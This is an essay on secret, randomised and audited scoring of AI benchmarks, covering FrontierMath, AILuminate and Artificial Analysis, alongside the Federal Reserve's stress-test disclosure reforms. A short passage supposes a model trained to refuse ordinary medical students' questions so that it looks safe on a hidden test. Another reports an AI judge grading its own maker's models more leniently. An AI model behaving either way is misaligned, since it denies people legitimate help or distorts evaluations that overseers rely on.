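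The Mistral judge still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal and could list that proposal's defects, so someone reading only the explanations would have missed the failure. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread, and the same judge worked normally on code reviews. Evaluators therefore have to test a new judge on their own material, with the prompt they will use.

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 gradings of anchor items before the new judge scores anything important. The evaluator first checks whether the marks have collapsed onto a few values. If they have, it should not use the judge. If the order of the items has then changed by more than the same judge's ordinary inconsistency, it should score everything again. If only the average has moved, it can convert the old scores. The thresholds gave the right diagnosis for two later pairs of judges, but Zhang and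 Yang had set them after seeing some of the data. Specially chosen anchors can also exaggerate a shift, as the Gemma result shows.

A newer judge is not necessarily better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared successively larger Qwen3 judges and successive MiniMax releases in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters in the Qwen3 judges brought a robust gain.

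### How often evaluators change their scoring now

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives an unusually full record of changes. The company introduced four versions of its index in 2025 and nine between January and November 2026. These are some of the changes to judges and weights in 2026:

| Month and version | Change to the scoring |
|---|---|
| January, 4.0 | Four categories with 25% of the weight each |
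| June, 4.1 | Weight on agent tasks raised to 34%; three judges for a test of professional work, GDPval-AA |
| August, 4.1.1 | One new judge in place of three older ones on three tests |
| September, 4.2 | Weight on held-out material doubled to 40% |
| September, 4.3.1 | Newer models in the panels that compare pairs of answers |
| October, 5.0 | Four equal categories again, with different tests in them |
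| November, 5.0.1 | More robust grading of a physics test, with all models graded again |

In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) described the GDPval-AA judges as a rotating panel. The first set of judges lasted about three months. The company names its judges and publishes its weights, so changing the judges does not keep the scoring function secret, and a developer can start studying a new judge on the day it appears.

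The reasons for the changes are mostly practical. Models had nearly mastered some tests, and twice in the first half of 2026 the company replaced a judge model because its maker had withdrawn it. Version 4.2 is the change most clearly aimed at gaming. Artificial Analysis (2026) said that the extra weight on held-out material would make the index harder to game. It also said it had deliberately delayed updates to keep the index stable during major model launches. A feedback budget would have required earlier updates during launches, because each launch brings more scores.

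Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the August change of judges moved most models' scores by less than a point and that the largest rise was 2.7 points. That rise is still more than half of GPT-6 Astra's 4-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in the next version. The company moved all its published scores to the new version, so no conversion formula is needed, but people who copy the scores elsewhere have to keep the versions apart themselves. Raschka, who maintains an online gallery of models, lists totals from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 separately and enters "N/A" if a model has no score under the newer one.

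One of the index's tests, AA-Briefcase, also uses a limited form of randomised scoring. Artificial Analysis assigns each rubric item to one of three judges by balanced sampling, then uses the same assignment for every model so that results stay comparable. A developer who received item-by-item results could therefore gradually learn which judge marks which item.

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, changed two of its scores for AI agents within two weeks. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, its steerability score had counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. Since 30 September 2026, the score has covered every turn that Arena can judge. On 12 October, Arena began using a language model instead of simple rules to spot failed computer commands. It also began counting failures per command instead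 of measuring how quickly a model recovered from a failure. Many models' scores shifted.

Both changes correct what the score rewards, which a new random draw from the old rules would not have done. Arena also promised to publish scores recalculated under the new methods, so users can compare models without converting the old scores.

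## What do reproducibility and outside scrutiny lose, and can they be restored?

Arena publicly explained what was wrong with its old scores and how it had corrected them, so outsiders could judge the corrections. When a scoring function is secret, outsiders can't recompute a score, find a mistake in the rubric, test whether the score measures what it is meant to, or rule out favouritism towards one company.

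In practice, outsiders can rarely recompute public scores either, so secrecy removes a check that few people carry out. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of model, benchmark and metric combinations, the record left out at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

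Losing the ability to find mistakes in a test is more serious. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that researchers corrected. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original set, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected one. The researchers could correct the set because its questions and answers were public.

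FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024, is mostly private, so very few people outside Epoch were in a position to notice errors in it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the final count in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in all. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the corrected version showed significantly higher mathematical ability, which means the errors had made models look less capable than they were.

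Tests of validity also need the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues needed access to medical rubrics to show that they rewarded padding. An evaluator who favoured model B could make it beat model A in the first worked example by giving enough weight to avoidance of sabotage. Someone who saw only the final ranking could not tell whether the evaluator had a good reason for that weight.

### The luck of the draw

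With randomised scoring, an evaluator can follow its procedure honestly twice and publish two different rankings. Suppose the scoring family has 20 equally weighted criteria, and the evaluator randomly draws some of them to score every model in a round. Model C meets 15 criteria and model D meets 14. Both meet the same 11, C alone meets four, D alone meets three, and neither meets the last two.

| Criteria drawn | C ahead | Tie | D ahead |
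|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 32% | 26% |
| 10 | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| All 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The weaker model comes first about a quarter of the time, and doubling the number of criteria hardly reduces this. In a test with 500 questions, most of this luck averages out if each question has its own rubric and its own draw. Adding questions doesn't average it out if the evaluator draws one judge or one set of weights for the whole round.

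The evaluator can repair the ranking by grading every model on all 20 criteria and publishing the average over the whole family next to the drawn score. This takes more grading, and if customers and journalists quote the average, developers will optimise for it and the draw will have no effect on them. The draw is therefore easier to defend for a decision, such as pass or fail, than for a ranking.

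### Hiding the content and publishing the design

In their paper on public and private benchmarks, Truong and colleagues recommend, as a general rule, keeping a benchmark's content private and refreshing it, and making its design fully public. The content is whatever produces the score: the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching answers to the key, and the formula that combines the results. The design is the account of what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

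This keeps most of the scoring function private. The rule is less clear about rubrics, because Truong and colleagues also list "scoring criteria" and "scoring methods" among the things to publish. On one workable reading, evaluators would publish the criteria and hide the weights, the judge and the thresholds. Readers of the worked example would then know that honesty, refusal and avoidance of sabotage all count, but not whether the evaluator had chosen weights that favoured A or B.

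Truong and colleagues test their rule on five cases. The trust ratings are their own judgement and not the result of a survey.

| Case | Hidden | Public | Trust in the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, the US college admissions test | Live questions | Test specifications, the reasons for them, validity studies | Not rated |
| NIST's face recognition test | Test images | Protocols, standard error rates, analyses of errors | High |
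| SEAL, Scale AI's leaderboards | Datasets and thresholds | Broad task categories, general method | Moderate |
| Chatbot Arena | Questions, until visitors type them | Ranking formula, votes, answers | Medium to high |
| HELM, from Stanford | Almost nothing, apart from some medical items | Prompts, outputs, scoring scripts | High |

The cases support hiding questions better than hiding the scoring rule. As Truong and colleagues describe them, only SEAL hides part of its rule, and SEAL has the lowest trust rating. Another possible reason for the low rating is that Scale AI, which runs SEAL, also sells training data to developers, so the tasks in its tests may resemble those it has sold to some of the companies it ranks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a critique of private evaluators, argues that this kind of overlap can bias results even when the evaluator acts in good faith.

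People can check a score without seeing how it works by comparing it with later outcomes. The College Board, which runs the SAT, publishes studies of how well SAT scores predict students' later grades, and people unfamiliar with the test can understand that evidence. An AI evaluator could likewise compare its secret scores with failures that users report after release. But a score for sabotage may have no such outcome to compare it with, because successful sabotage might go unnoticed.

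NIST is trusted partly because it has nothing to sell. Chatbot Arena shows the limits of openness. Anyone can audit its formula, but large companies' models still get more matches and stay listed longer than open-weight ones. Some critics of the compromise want everything public because they think any hidden part favours whoever has privileged access to it, and they can cite FrontierMath as an example.

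### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath. According to Epoch's figures in Fortune (2025), models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had solved less than 2%. That day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, then reported that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements and stopped using ordinary email for the problems, to protect a test that they thought no AI company could see.

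Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments. He wrote that Epoch's contract had barred it from naming the funder until around the launch of o3, that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and that a "verbal agreement" ruled out training on them. He added that a held-out set, which OpenAI had not seen, let Epoch verify results independently. But Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that the set was still in development and that Epoch had not yet verified the 25%, although he personally believed the score. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave a third account, in which OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and would receive the questions but not the solutions for the 50 held-out ones.

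A company that promises not to train on the problems can still benefit from access to them. As commenters on the post pointed out, OpenAI could score many experimental models on FrontierMath and keep the changes that helped, which its rivals could not do. Epoch could test any model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. An outside auditor would have needed the consent of one of the companies being tested to see them.

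Later results give some idea of whether OpenAI's access to solutions helped. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compare results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had and on those whose solutions it lacked. Tier 4 is the benchmark's hardest set.

| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
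| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI had never had access to. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems for which OpenAI had the solutions. Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps statistically significant, but with only 53 held-out problems, the 10-point gap is compatible with anything from a disadvantage of about 5 points to an advantage of about 25. The tests also predate the June 2026 corrections, so many of the problems had errors. There is no sign here that OpenAI gained from its access, but the comparison is too small to rule out a moderate gain, and the models tested were later than o3.

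Epoch now states the exact extent of OpenAI's access when it reports such results. Disclosing this doesn't make an evaluation any less secret, and it would have prevented most of the dispute.

### Committing to the scoring function in advance

An evaluator can use a hash to prove that it did not change a secret rule after seeing the results. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A round of randomised scoring could run as follows.

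1. The evaluator writes the whole scoring function into a file: the rubric, weights and pass mark, the judge's exact version and instructions, and the treatment of missing answers. The file lists every candidate in the family, numbered, with its odds.
2. It adds a long random string to the file and publishes the hash. Without the random string, a developer could guess the contents and check the guesses. Five weights in steps of 0.05 allow only 10,626 combinations, which a laptop can hash in moments.
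3. The developers freeze their models. A developer who hands over the model's weights can publish a hash of them too.
4. The evaluator runs the models and publishes a hash of the transcripts, so that it can't quietly rerun a model once it knows which rule will apply.
5. A public random number selects the candidate. The evaluator has named its source and time in advance, for example the output of a public randomness service at noon on a certain day. With eight equally likely candidates numbered 0 to 7, the number 1,234,567 leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 8 and selects the last one.
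6. The evaluator scores the transcripts and publishes the results.
7. When it retires the scoring function, it releases the file. Anyone can recalculate the hash, repeat the draw and, with the transcripts and the judge, regrade the models.

The public number matters because an evaluator that tossed its own coin could keep tossing until the model it favoured came out ahead. With two sets of weights, an evaluator that made up to five private tosses would get the result it wanted 31 times in 32. An evaluator that uses one fixed secret rule can skip the fifth step.

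A matching hash proves that the released file existed before the developers froze their models, but the scoring rule in the file may still be a bad one. If Epoch had published a hash of FrontierMath in November 2024, it would have proved that the answer key had not changed, even though the key contained errors. A fair draw from eight rubrics is no protection if all eight reward the same company's style. The hash also can't show whether the evaluator shared the file with a friend. An evaluator could even publish several hashes under different names and later reveal only the file that suited it, so each round needs a single official commitment, published where everyone can see it.

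Regrading may also fail for practical reasons. The company that makes the judge may have withdrawn it, and even if it hasn't, the judge's marks vary from one reading to the next. An evaluator who wants exact repeats could keep a copy of an open-weights judge, but developers who guess which judge it is can then study it too.

### A sealed exam

Cruz and Aji design an event, modelled on the mathematics olympiads, that relies on temporary secrecy. The organisers collect hard tasks, seal them together with their scoring code, and publish a hash of the encrypted bundle. Developers then submit one frozen model each. The organisers run every model with the same software and limits, and afterwards release the tasks, the scoring code and the software. Each developer submits only once, before anyone outside the task committee has seen a task, so it can't have many versions scored and publish only the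 best.

The organisers publish a syllabus in advance that states how they will combine the scores. In Cruz and Aji's example, the overall score is a plain average across tasks. Only the metric for each task remains sealed, so developers know that breadth counts but not how each task will be scored.

If the organisers find an error in the scoring code during the event, the plan requires them to disclose it, correct the code and rerun every submission. The corrected code no longer matches the published hash, so outsiders need both versions to see what changed. The rule also leaves the organisers some discretion, since they may look harder for errors when a result surprises them. A fixed appeals period, open to every developer, would reduce this problem.

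A company that keeps its model on its own servers weakens the arrangement, because the organisers can't confirm that the model stayed the same or that no other software helped it. Cruz and Aji suggest asking some questions twice to detect changes, and listing results from these models separately from those the organisers ran themselves. They have not yet held an event. They also warn that a handful of tasks may, like a small random draw, favour whichever abilities happened to be chosen.

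For an evaluator with a good rubric, the biggest drawback of a sealed exam is that the rubric can be used only once. After the release, developers can train on everything in it and study it for hints about the next exam. Sealed exams therefore suit an annual test better than a weekly leaderboard.

### Auditors who can see everything

An evaluator who wants to keep using a scoring function can show it to an auditor instead of publishing it. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarking, aims to let an auditor check the quality of a private benchmark. For a scoring function, the auditor would read the rubric and weights, test the judge on answers already known to be good or bad, and regrade a sample by hand. A random sample of 60 gradings has a 95% chance of containing at least one mistake if the judge is wrong in 5% of cases, but only a 45% chance if it is wrong in 1%.

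Expert review can miss many errors, as it did with the FrontierMath problems, which mathematicians wrote and vetted but 42% of which still needed correction or removal. A public benchmark gets a more varied set of readers, including developers whose models lost marks, who have the strongest motive to look for errors. An evaluator could recreate some of that motive by letting a developer nominate an auditor to examine its own model's result. The auditor would have to be bound not to tell the developer how the scoring works, and each additional auditor is another person who could leak that information.

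Secure hardware can reduce how much outsiders have to trust the auditor. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the auditor and the model's owner load the audit code, the test data and the model into a protected part of a computer that neither can look inside. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement of what it ran, and the result goes into a public register. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a similar set-up in Google DeepMind's pilot, which hid the model's weights from the evaluators and the prompts from Google. CAISI, the AI testing centre within NIST, has signed a research agreement with OpenMined to develop such methods.

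If the evaluator ran its judge and rubric inside the protected hardware, the signed statement could include the hash from the second step above. Outsiders would then know that the promised scoring function had graded the promised model before that function was retired. But this wouldn't show that the rubric was fair, so someone would still have to read it.

### Releasing part of the record

CAISI advises evaluators to share transcripts because outsiders can use them to find flaws and differences in how evaluations are run. It cites SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software bugs. The benchmark's public logs let people later measure how much models had gained from a loophole in the version histories stored with the tasks. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they were running one version of SWE-bench without internet access, while CAISI was allowing access.

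For an evaluator with a private test, CAISI recommends releasing a representative subset of the tasks and holding back the rest. If that is impossible, it suggests publishing the settings and the method used to look for cheating. A subset shows what ordinary results look like but can easily miss rare faults. If a model cheated in 5 of 500 transcripts and the evaluator released a random 50, there would be only a 41% chance that the release included any of the five.

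Transcripts can also reveal more than the evaluator intends. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) used a benchmark under an agreement not to publish its questions, and stored only a hash of each prompt. A check before release still found 5,669 matches with the secret questions in 198 files, because the models had restated the questions in their reasoning. The paper therefore released its derived figures openly, but released the raw transcripts only under the benchmark's access conditions.

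A secret rubric is safer in this respect because the judge sees it but the model under test does not. However, a judge that explains its marks will often repeat the criterion it is applying, so an evaluator who wants to publish transcripts should remove the judge's explanations first. Even then, each transcript published with its score reveals a little about the judge.

*M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark with private questions, combines several partial releases. Its creators plan to publish a simplified version of their software and, for each language, ten to twenty practice grammar items that were never part of the live test. They argue that another team could build a comparable test from their written procedure. They also argue that readers can trust the scores without seeing the questions, because professional annotators have checked the panel of judges. A second test built from the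 same procedure would be a useful check on the first, arguably a better one than rerunning the same questions. But a team would have to pay for it, and until one does, readers have only the creators' own account of how well the judges agreed with the annotators.

### Publishing a randomised answer key

*CapBencher* describes a way for anyone to run the scoring without seeing the true answers. The evaluator rewrites each question so that it has several correct answers, then publishes one of them, chosen at random, as the key. For example, a question might ask for a sum and tell the model to add either 1 or 2 to the result. If the sum is 56, both 57 and 58 are correct, but the key contains only one of them.

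A perfect model that has never seen the key will match it half the time. On 200 such questions it should score about 100, with a standard deviation of 7. A model that scores 130 has almost certainly learned from the key, so the ceiling also helps evaluators detect leaks. In this form of randomised scoring, the evaluator makes the draw once and then publishes it, with no need for a secret judge or an auditor.

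Randomising the key makes comparisons between models noisier. Two models that would answer 80% and 76% of the original questions correctly can expect to score 40% and 38% against the randomised key. Their order stays the same on average, but the gap is half as large, and an evaluator would need more than five times as many questions to detect it with the same confidence. The 50% ceiling can also fail to expose cheating by a weaker model. A model that can answer 60% of the questions without cheating should score 30%, and it could memorise more than a quarter of the key before its score reached 50%. The method also depends on questions with definite answers, and it is hard to see how an evaluator could apply it to a rubric that grades medical advice.

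### What MLCommons says about its secret judge

MLCommons can't use commitment followed by release for AILuminate as long as it keeps the benchmark's judges confidential. MLCommons (2026) justifies the private design with figures from BenchRisk, an independent framework that rates benchmarks for reliability. The median BenchRisk score for longevity across 26 AI benchmarks was 5 out of 100.

MLCommons does disclose a good deal about the judging. According to Ghosh and colleagues, some of the judges are open safety classifiers that MLCommons has tuned, and others are general language models with special instructions. The tuning data came from responses to the practice prompts, each labelled by majority vote among three people. MLCommons chose its method of combining the verdicts mainly to keep missed violations rare and make results repeatable. Ghosh and colleagues also admit that the judges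 raise many false alarms, that judging errors are the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, and that the margin of error for one result can cover more than one grade.

MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists four kinds of test:

| Test | Prompts | Judge | Can the developer publish the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, public | Open-source | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000, under licence | Open-source | No |
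| Online practice | 12,000, under licence | Private | No |
| Official | 12,000, confidential | Private | Yes |

Anyone can run the demo test, but it uses a different judge from the official test, so a conflicting result does not show that the official one was wrong. The online practice test lets developers try their systems with the real judge before the official test. This helps honest developers, but it also leaks information about the judge, especially if MLCommons returns a verdict for every response.

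Ghosh and colleagues explain that using a panel of judges avoids relying on one model that might favour its own maker's systems. Anthropic did find GPT-5 milder towards some of OpenAI's models. But outsiders who don't know which models are on the panel can't check whether it has solved the problem. MLCommons could expose favouritism without identifying the judges by publishing how often each one, under a code name, disagrees with human raters about each company's models.

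Most of AILuminate's grades compare a system with a reference, and false alarms can distort that comparison. Ghosh and colleagues say that false alarms also raise the reference's measured violation rate, which substantially reduces their effect on the grades. Some of the effect remains. Suppose the judge catches every violation but wrongly flags 2% of acceptable responses. A system that actually violates the standard in 1% of its responses, against 2% for the reference, has half the reference's rate and deserves "Very Good". The judge would report about 2.98% for the system and 3.96% for the reference, a ratio of 0.75, which earns only "Good". No system could be "Excellent" under this judge, because even a perfect one would appear to violate the standard in 2% of its responses, far above the limit of 0.1%.

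A reader who knew how often the judge errs in each direction could correct for this:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − false alarm rate − miss rate).

For the system in the example, that gives (0.0298 − 0.02) / 0.98, or 1%. The correction assumes that the judge errs equally often on every company's models, so the evaluator would need to publish the two rates separately for each system it grades. A developer would learn very little from those rates about how to fool the judge.

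## Can a regulator rely on a score that the regulated firm cannot see?

A company can ignore an AILuminate grade it distrusts because the grade has no legal force, but the largest US banks don't have that option with the Federal Reserve's annual stress test. For more than a decade the Fed scored them with models whose full equations it did not disclose, and from 2020 the score helped set how much capital each bank had to hold. Bank lobby groups sued in December 2024. The Fed published the models in October 2025 and made annual publication a rule in September 2026.

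### From an imagined recession to a capital requirement

A bank's capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. Regulators measure it as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans and investments count for more.

Each year the Fed writes a scenario for a severe recession. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment peaks at 10% and house prices fall by about 30%. According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Fed feeds the scenario and detailed data from each bank into 21 component models. Some estimate losses on loans, others estimate trading losses or income, and the last few combine the results into a capital ratio for each of nine quarters. Many of the models are regressions, which are formulas fitted to past data, such as how often borrowers defaulted when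 unemployment rose. The Fed assumes that the bank's balance sheet does not change during the recession, so a bank can't improve its result by planning to stop lending.

The result sets the bank's stress capital buffer:

buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends,

with dividends also measured against risk-weighted assets, and a minimum of 2.5%. Suppose a bank starts at 12%, falls to 9% in the scenario and plans dividends worth 0.5%. Its buffer is 3.5%, which comes on top of the 4.5% that every bank must hold. If its risk-weighted assets are $1 trillion, a model that overstates its losses by 0.2 percentage points makes it hold $2 billion too much. A bank that dips into its buffer can stay open, but it faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

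### What the Fed kept secret, and why

Before October 2025, the Fed described the structure of its models, named the main variables and gave loss rates for some hypothetical portfolios. It did not publish the complete equations and coefficients, so banks never saw the whole scoring function. It released each year's scenario in February, after the date of its snapshot of the banks' portfolios, so the portfolios it tested were already fixed when banks saw the scenario.

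Michael Barr, who led the Fed's bank supervision from 2022 to early 2025, defended this arrangement in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025). He argued that full disclosure would show banks which assets are riskier than the models estimate. Banks could then move into those assets and lower their capital requirements without becoming much safer. He also expected them to spend less on their own risk management. If every bank relied on the Fed's models, they would all miss the same dangers, a problem that economists call model monoculture. A published AI rubric could have the same effect if developers gave up their own tests and worked only to the regulator's.

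The secrecy was easier to defend before 2020. Until then, the Fed could block a bank's plans to pay shareholders, partly on its own judgement of how well the bank planned for losses. Banks complained that this was subjective and unpredictable, so the Fed replaced it with the buffer formula. Barr now thinks the change made the test less like supervision and more like regulation. The change also weakened the legal case for secrecy, since a formula that fixes a legal requirement looks a lot like a rule, and US agencies normally have to publish rules in draft.

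### The lawsuit and the new rules

The plaintiffs, including the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, argued that the models and scenarios were in effect rules, and that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make rules, required the Fed to publish them and invite comments first. The Fed had promised to do much of this just before the suit. In May 2025 the two sides agreed to pause the case while the Fed prepared its new measures, as *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn* reported. The Fed changed its policy before any court had decided whether the law required it.

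On 24 October 2025 the Fed published the equations, variables and coefficients of its models, their assumptions and limitations, and the alternatives it had considered. It proposed to do this every year by 15 May, before the results come out in June. It would also invite comments before making a "material" change, meaning one that could move a single bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points, or move the banks' ratios by an average of 0.1 points in either direction. Because the Fed would assess each change separately, two changes that each lowered the same bank's ratio by 0.15 points could take effect together without consultation, provided they had little effect on the other banks.

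The Fed keeps some details hidden until the banks' positions are fixed. Banks can now comment on a draft scenario in the autumn, so the Fed proposed moving its snapshot of their portfolios from 31 December to 30 September. It also proposed widening the period from which it picks the date for measuring trading positions, from five months to a full year. A bank that doesn't know the date can't make itself look safe for just that day. This is much like a private draw from a public family, except that the Fed chooses the date rather than drawing it at random.

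In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) froze banks' capital buffers until 2027 so that it could correct the models in response to comments before they affected any bank's capital. It still ran the 2026 test, mostly with the previous year's models. All 32 banks stayed above the minimum, and the Federal Reserve (2026) confirmed that the results would not change any bank's capital requirement.

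The Federal Reserve (2026) adopted the final rules on 30 September. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the vote was 6–1, with Barr against. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* summarises the Fed's announcement. The rules are largely those proposed in 2025, and the public can comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks a year instead of one, and the Fed will count whichever causes the bigger loss. This is like publishing two rubrics for an AI evaluation and counting the lower score.

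From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's two most recent results, to make requirements steadier. It expects the rules as a whole to cut year-to-year swings by about half. Averaging alone would halve the typical change if results varied independently from year to year, because each new result replaces the one from two years earlier and moves the average by half the difference between them. Averaging does little against gaming, though. A trick that lowers a bank's projected losses by 1 point in a single year still lowers its buffer by half a point for two years, unless the bank is already at the 2.5% minimum.

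### Evidence that banks game the test

Barr's best example is from the late 2010s, when some banks bought "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the stress test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But in a real downturn the banks would have had to keep renewing them, and the price would soon have become prohibitive. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

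The banks did this while the equations were secret. They needed to know only that the test would involve a severe recession, which anyone could guess. The episode is good evidence that banks will game the test when they can, but it can't show how much more they would do if they had the equations. Barr also points to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two US mortgage giants, whose official stress test had become formulaic before the 2008 crisis and missed the risks they were taking. That failure seems to be as much a warning about rules that change too slowly as about rules that firms can read.

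The new system is slower, which is a drawback. During the Covid pandemic, hotel vacancy rates went far outside the historical data, and the Fed adjusted its property-loan model in the middle of a test to avoid absurd results. It would now have to invite comments before making a similar adjustment if the change were material.

The Fed acknowledged in its proposal that disclosing the models would make it easier for banks to arrange their holdings around them, and it cited research on how banks behave around test dates, but it did not estimate the size of the effect. Barr objected to this omission in October 2025 (*Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*). He added that the Fed could not reverse the disclosure if it proved a mistake, at least until it had replaced the models with substantially different ones.

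Barr also predicted a "one-way ratchet", in which banks object to whatever raises their requirements and say nothing about risks that the models underestimate. By his figures, the proposed models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios by about 1 percentage point, or $115 billion. The new model of banks' revenue offsets most of this increase. Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025) estimated in a memo to the Fed's board, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, that all the changes together would have lowered buffers by an average of 0.23 percentage points over two years of tests. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the revenue model relies on the banking industry's own estimates and so gives banks a reason to make those estimates more optimistic. All these figures describe the effect of the Fed's changes to its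 models, so they don't measure how much banks gamed them.

The case for disclosure rested mostly on fairness and planning. Waller (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, expected it to improve accountability and bring in useful criticism of the models. Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as head of supervision, complained of limited transparency, large swings from year to year and the lack of any meaningful appeals process, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). Unpredictability seems to have changed what banks did. Barr recounts that large banks said the unpredictability of the pre-2020 system made them hold more capital and plan smaller payouts. The Fed also argued that more predictable requirements might encourage lending, but the study it cited for this concerns regulatory uncertainty, not secret models. Neither side had measured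 how much gaming the secrecy prevented or how much useful lending it discouraged.

### When secrecy discourages good investment

Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams (2023) study this trade-off in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, which the Fed cites in its proposal. In their theory, revealing the regulator's model lets banks game it, but keeping it secret may lead them to avoid socially beneficial investments for fear of failing the test.

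An invented example shows how both can happen. A bank can make one of ten kinds of loan, six sound and four unsound, and it knows which are which. The regulator has only an imperfect model, which passes five of the six sound kinds and one of the four unsound ones. The bank earns 5 from a sound loan and 8 from an unsound one. It can also buy government bonds, which earn 1 and always pass.

If the regulator publishes the model, the bank makes the unsound loan that passes and earns 8. If the model is secret and the bank knows only the odds, its choice depends on what it loses by failing.

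| Loss from failing the test | Expected profit, sound loan | Expected profit, unsound loan | Profit from bonds | The bank's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 1 | Unsound loan |
| 12 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1 | Sound loan |
| 30 | 0.0 | −14.5 | 1 | Bonds |

Secrecy works well in the middle row. In the top row, the bank gambles anyway, although the test still catches three in four unsound loans. In the bottom row, the bank makes no loans because it can't rule out that a sound one will fail the test.

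In that last case, whether the regulator should publish the model depends on how much harm unsound loans do. Suppose any loan brings society a benefit of 10, before subtracting the harm an unsound one does. If that harm is 4, publishing leaves society 6 better off than secrecy, because the bank at least lends. If it is 25, publishing leaves society 15 worse off.

Leitner and Williams point out that the regulator can also keep the model secret and make the test easier. In the bottom row, suppose the test passed all the sound kinds of loan and two of the four unsound ones. A sound loan would then always earn 5, an unsound one would lose 7 on average, and the bank would make sound loans. However, an easier test catches fewer bad risks, and they find that some disclosure can still be better, for instance if banks have a strong appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls are not very costly. The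 case for secrecy is strongest when shortfalls would be very costly and banks will keep making good loans without seeing the model.

A hidden score may also deter some firms from building a product at all. An AI developer afraid of a hidden test for biological risk might train its model to refuse ordinary questions from medical students, and the regulator would see only an excellent safety score.

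### Notice, reasons and appeal

To contest a regulator's decision, a firm needs advance notice of what the regulator expects, reasons why it fell short, and an appeal to someone who can change the result. The banks had some of each before 2025. They knew the general method, received their results, and had 15 days to ask the Fed to reconsider a buffer. The Fed decides those requests itself and chooses whether to hold a hearing.

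Bowman's description of appeals was a little too bleak, since Goldman Sachs persuaded the Fed in 2024 to cut the bank's buffer from 6.4% to 6.2%. But a bank can only argue that its result looks odd unless it has the equations it needs to recalculate the result and point to the step that went wrong. The Fed asked for ideas on improving the 15-day process but did not propose to change it.

The table compares what is left of these protections under each form of scoring.

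| Arrangement | Notice | Reasons | What an appeal can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public rule | The whole rule | The full calculation | The calculation and the rule |
| Secret rule | The general standard | The score, perhaps with a summary | Very little, unless an independent auditor may see the rule |
| Public family, private draw | Every candidate and its odds | The candidate drawn and the full calculation | The draw, the calculation and every candidate |
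| Secret family | That there will be a draw | The score, or the calculation if the evaluator names the candidate | The calculation at most, but not the other candidates |

If the regulator publishes a family of candidate scoring functions and draws one privately, the firm keeps nearly all the protections it would have under a public score. The regulator can invite comments on all the candidates before the test, as the Fed now does with its models, and can publish a commitment in advance that lets the firm check the draw. The firm does lose certainty about which standard it has to meet.

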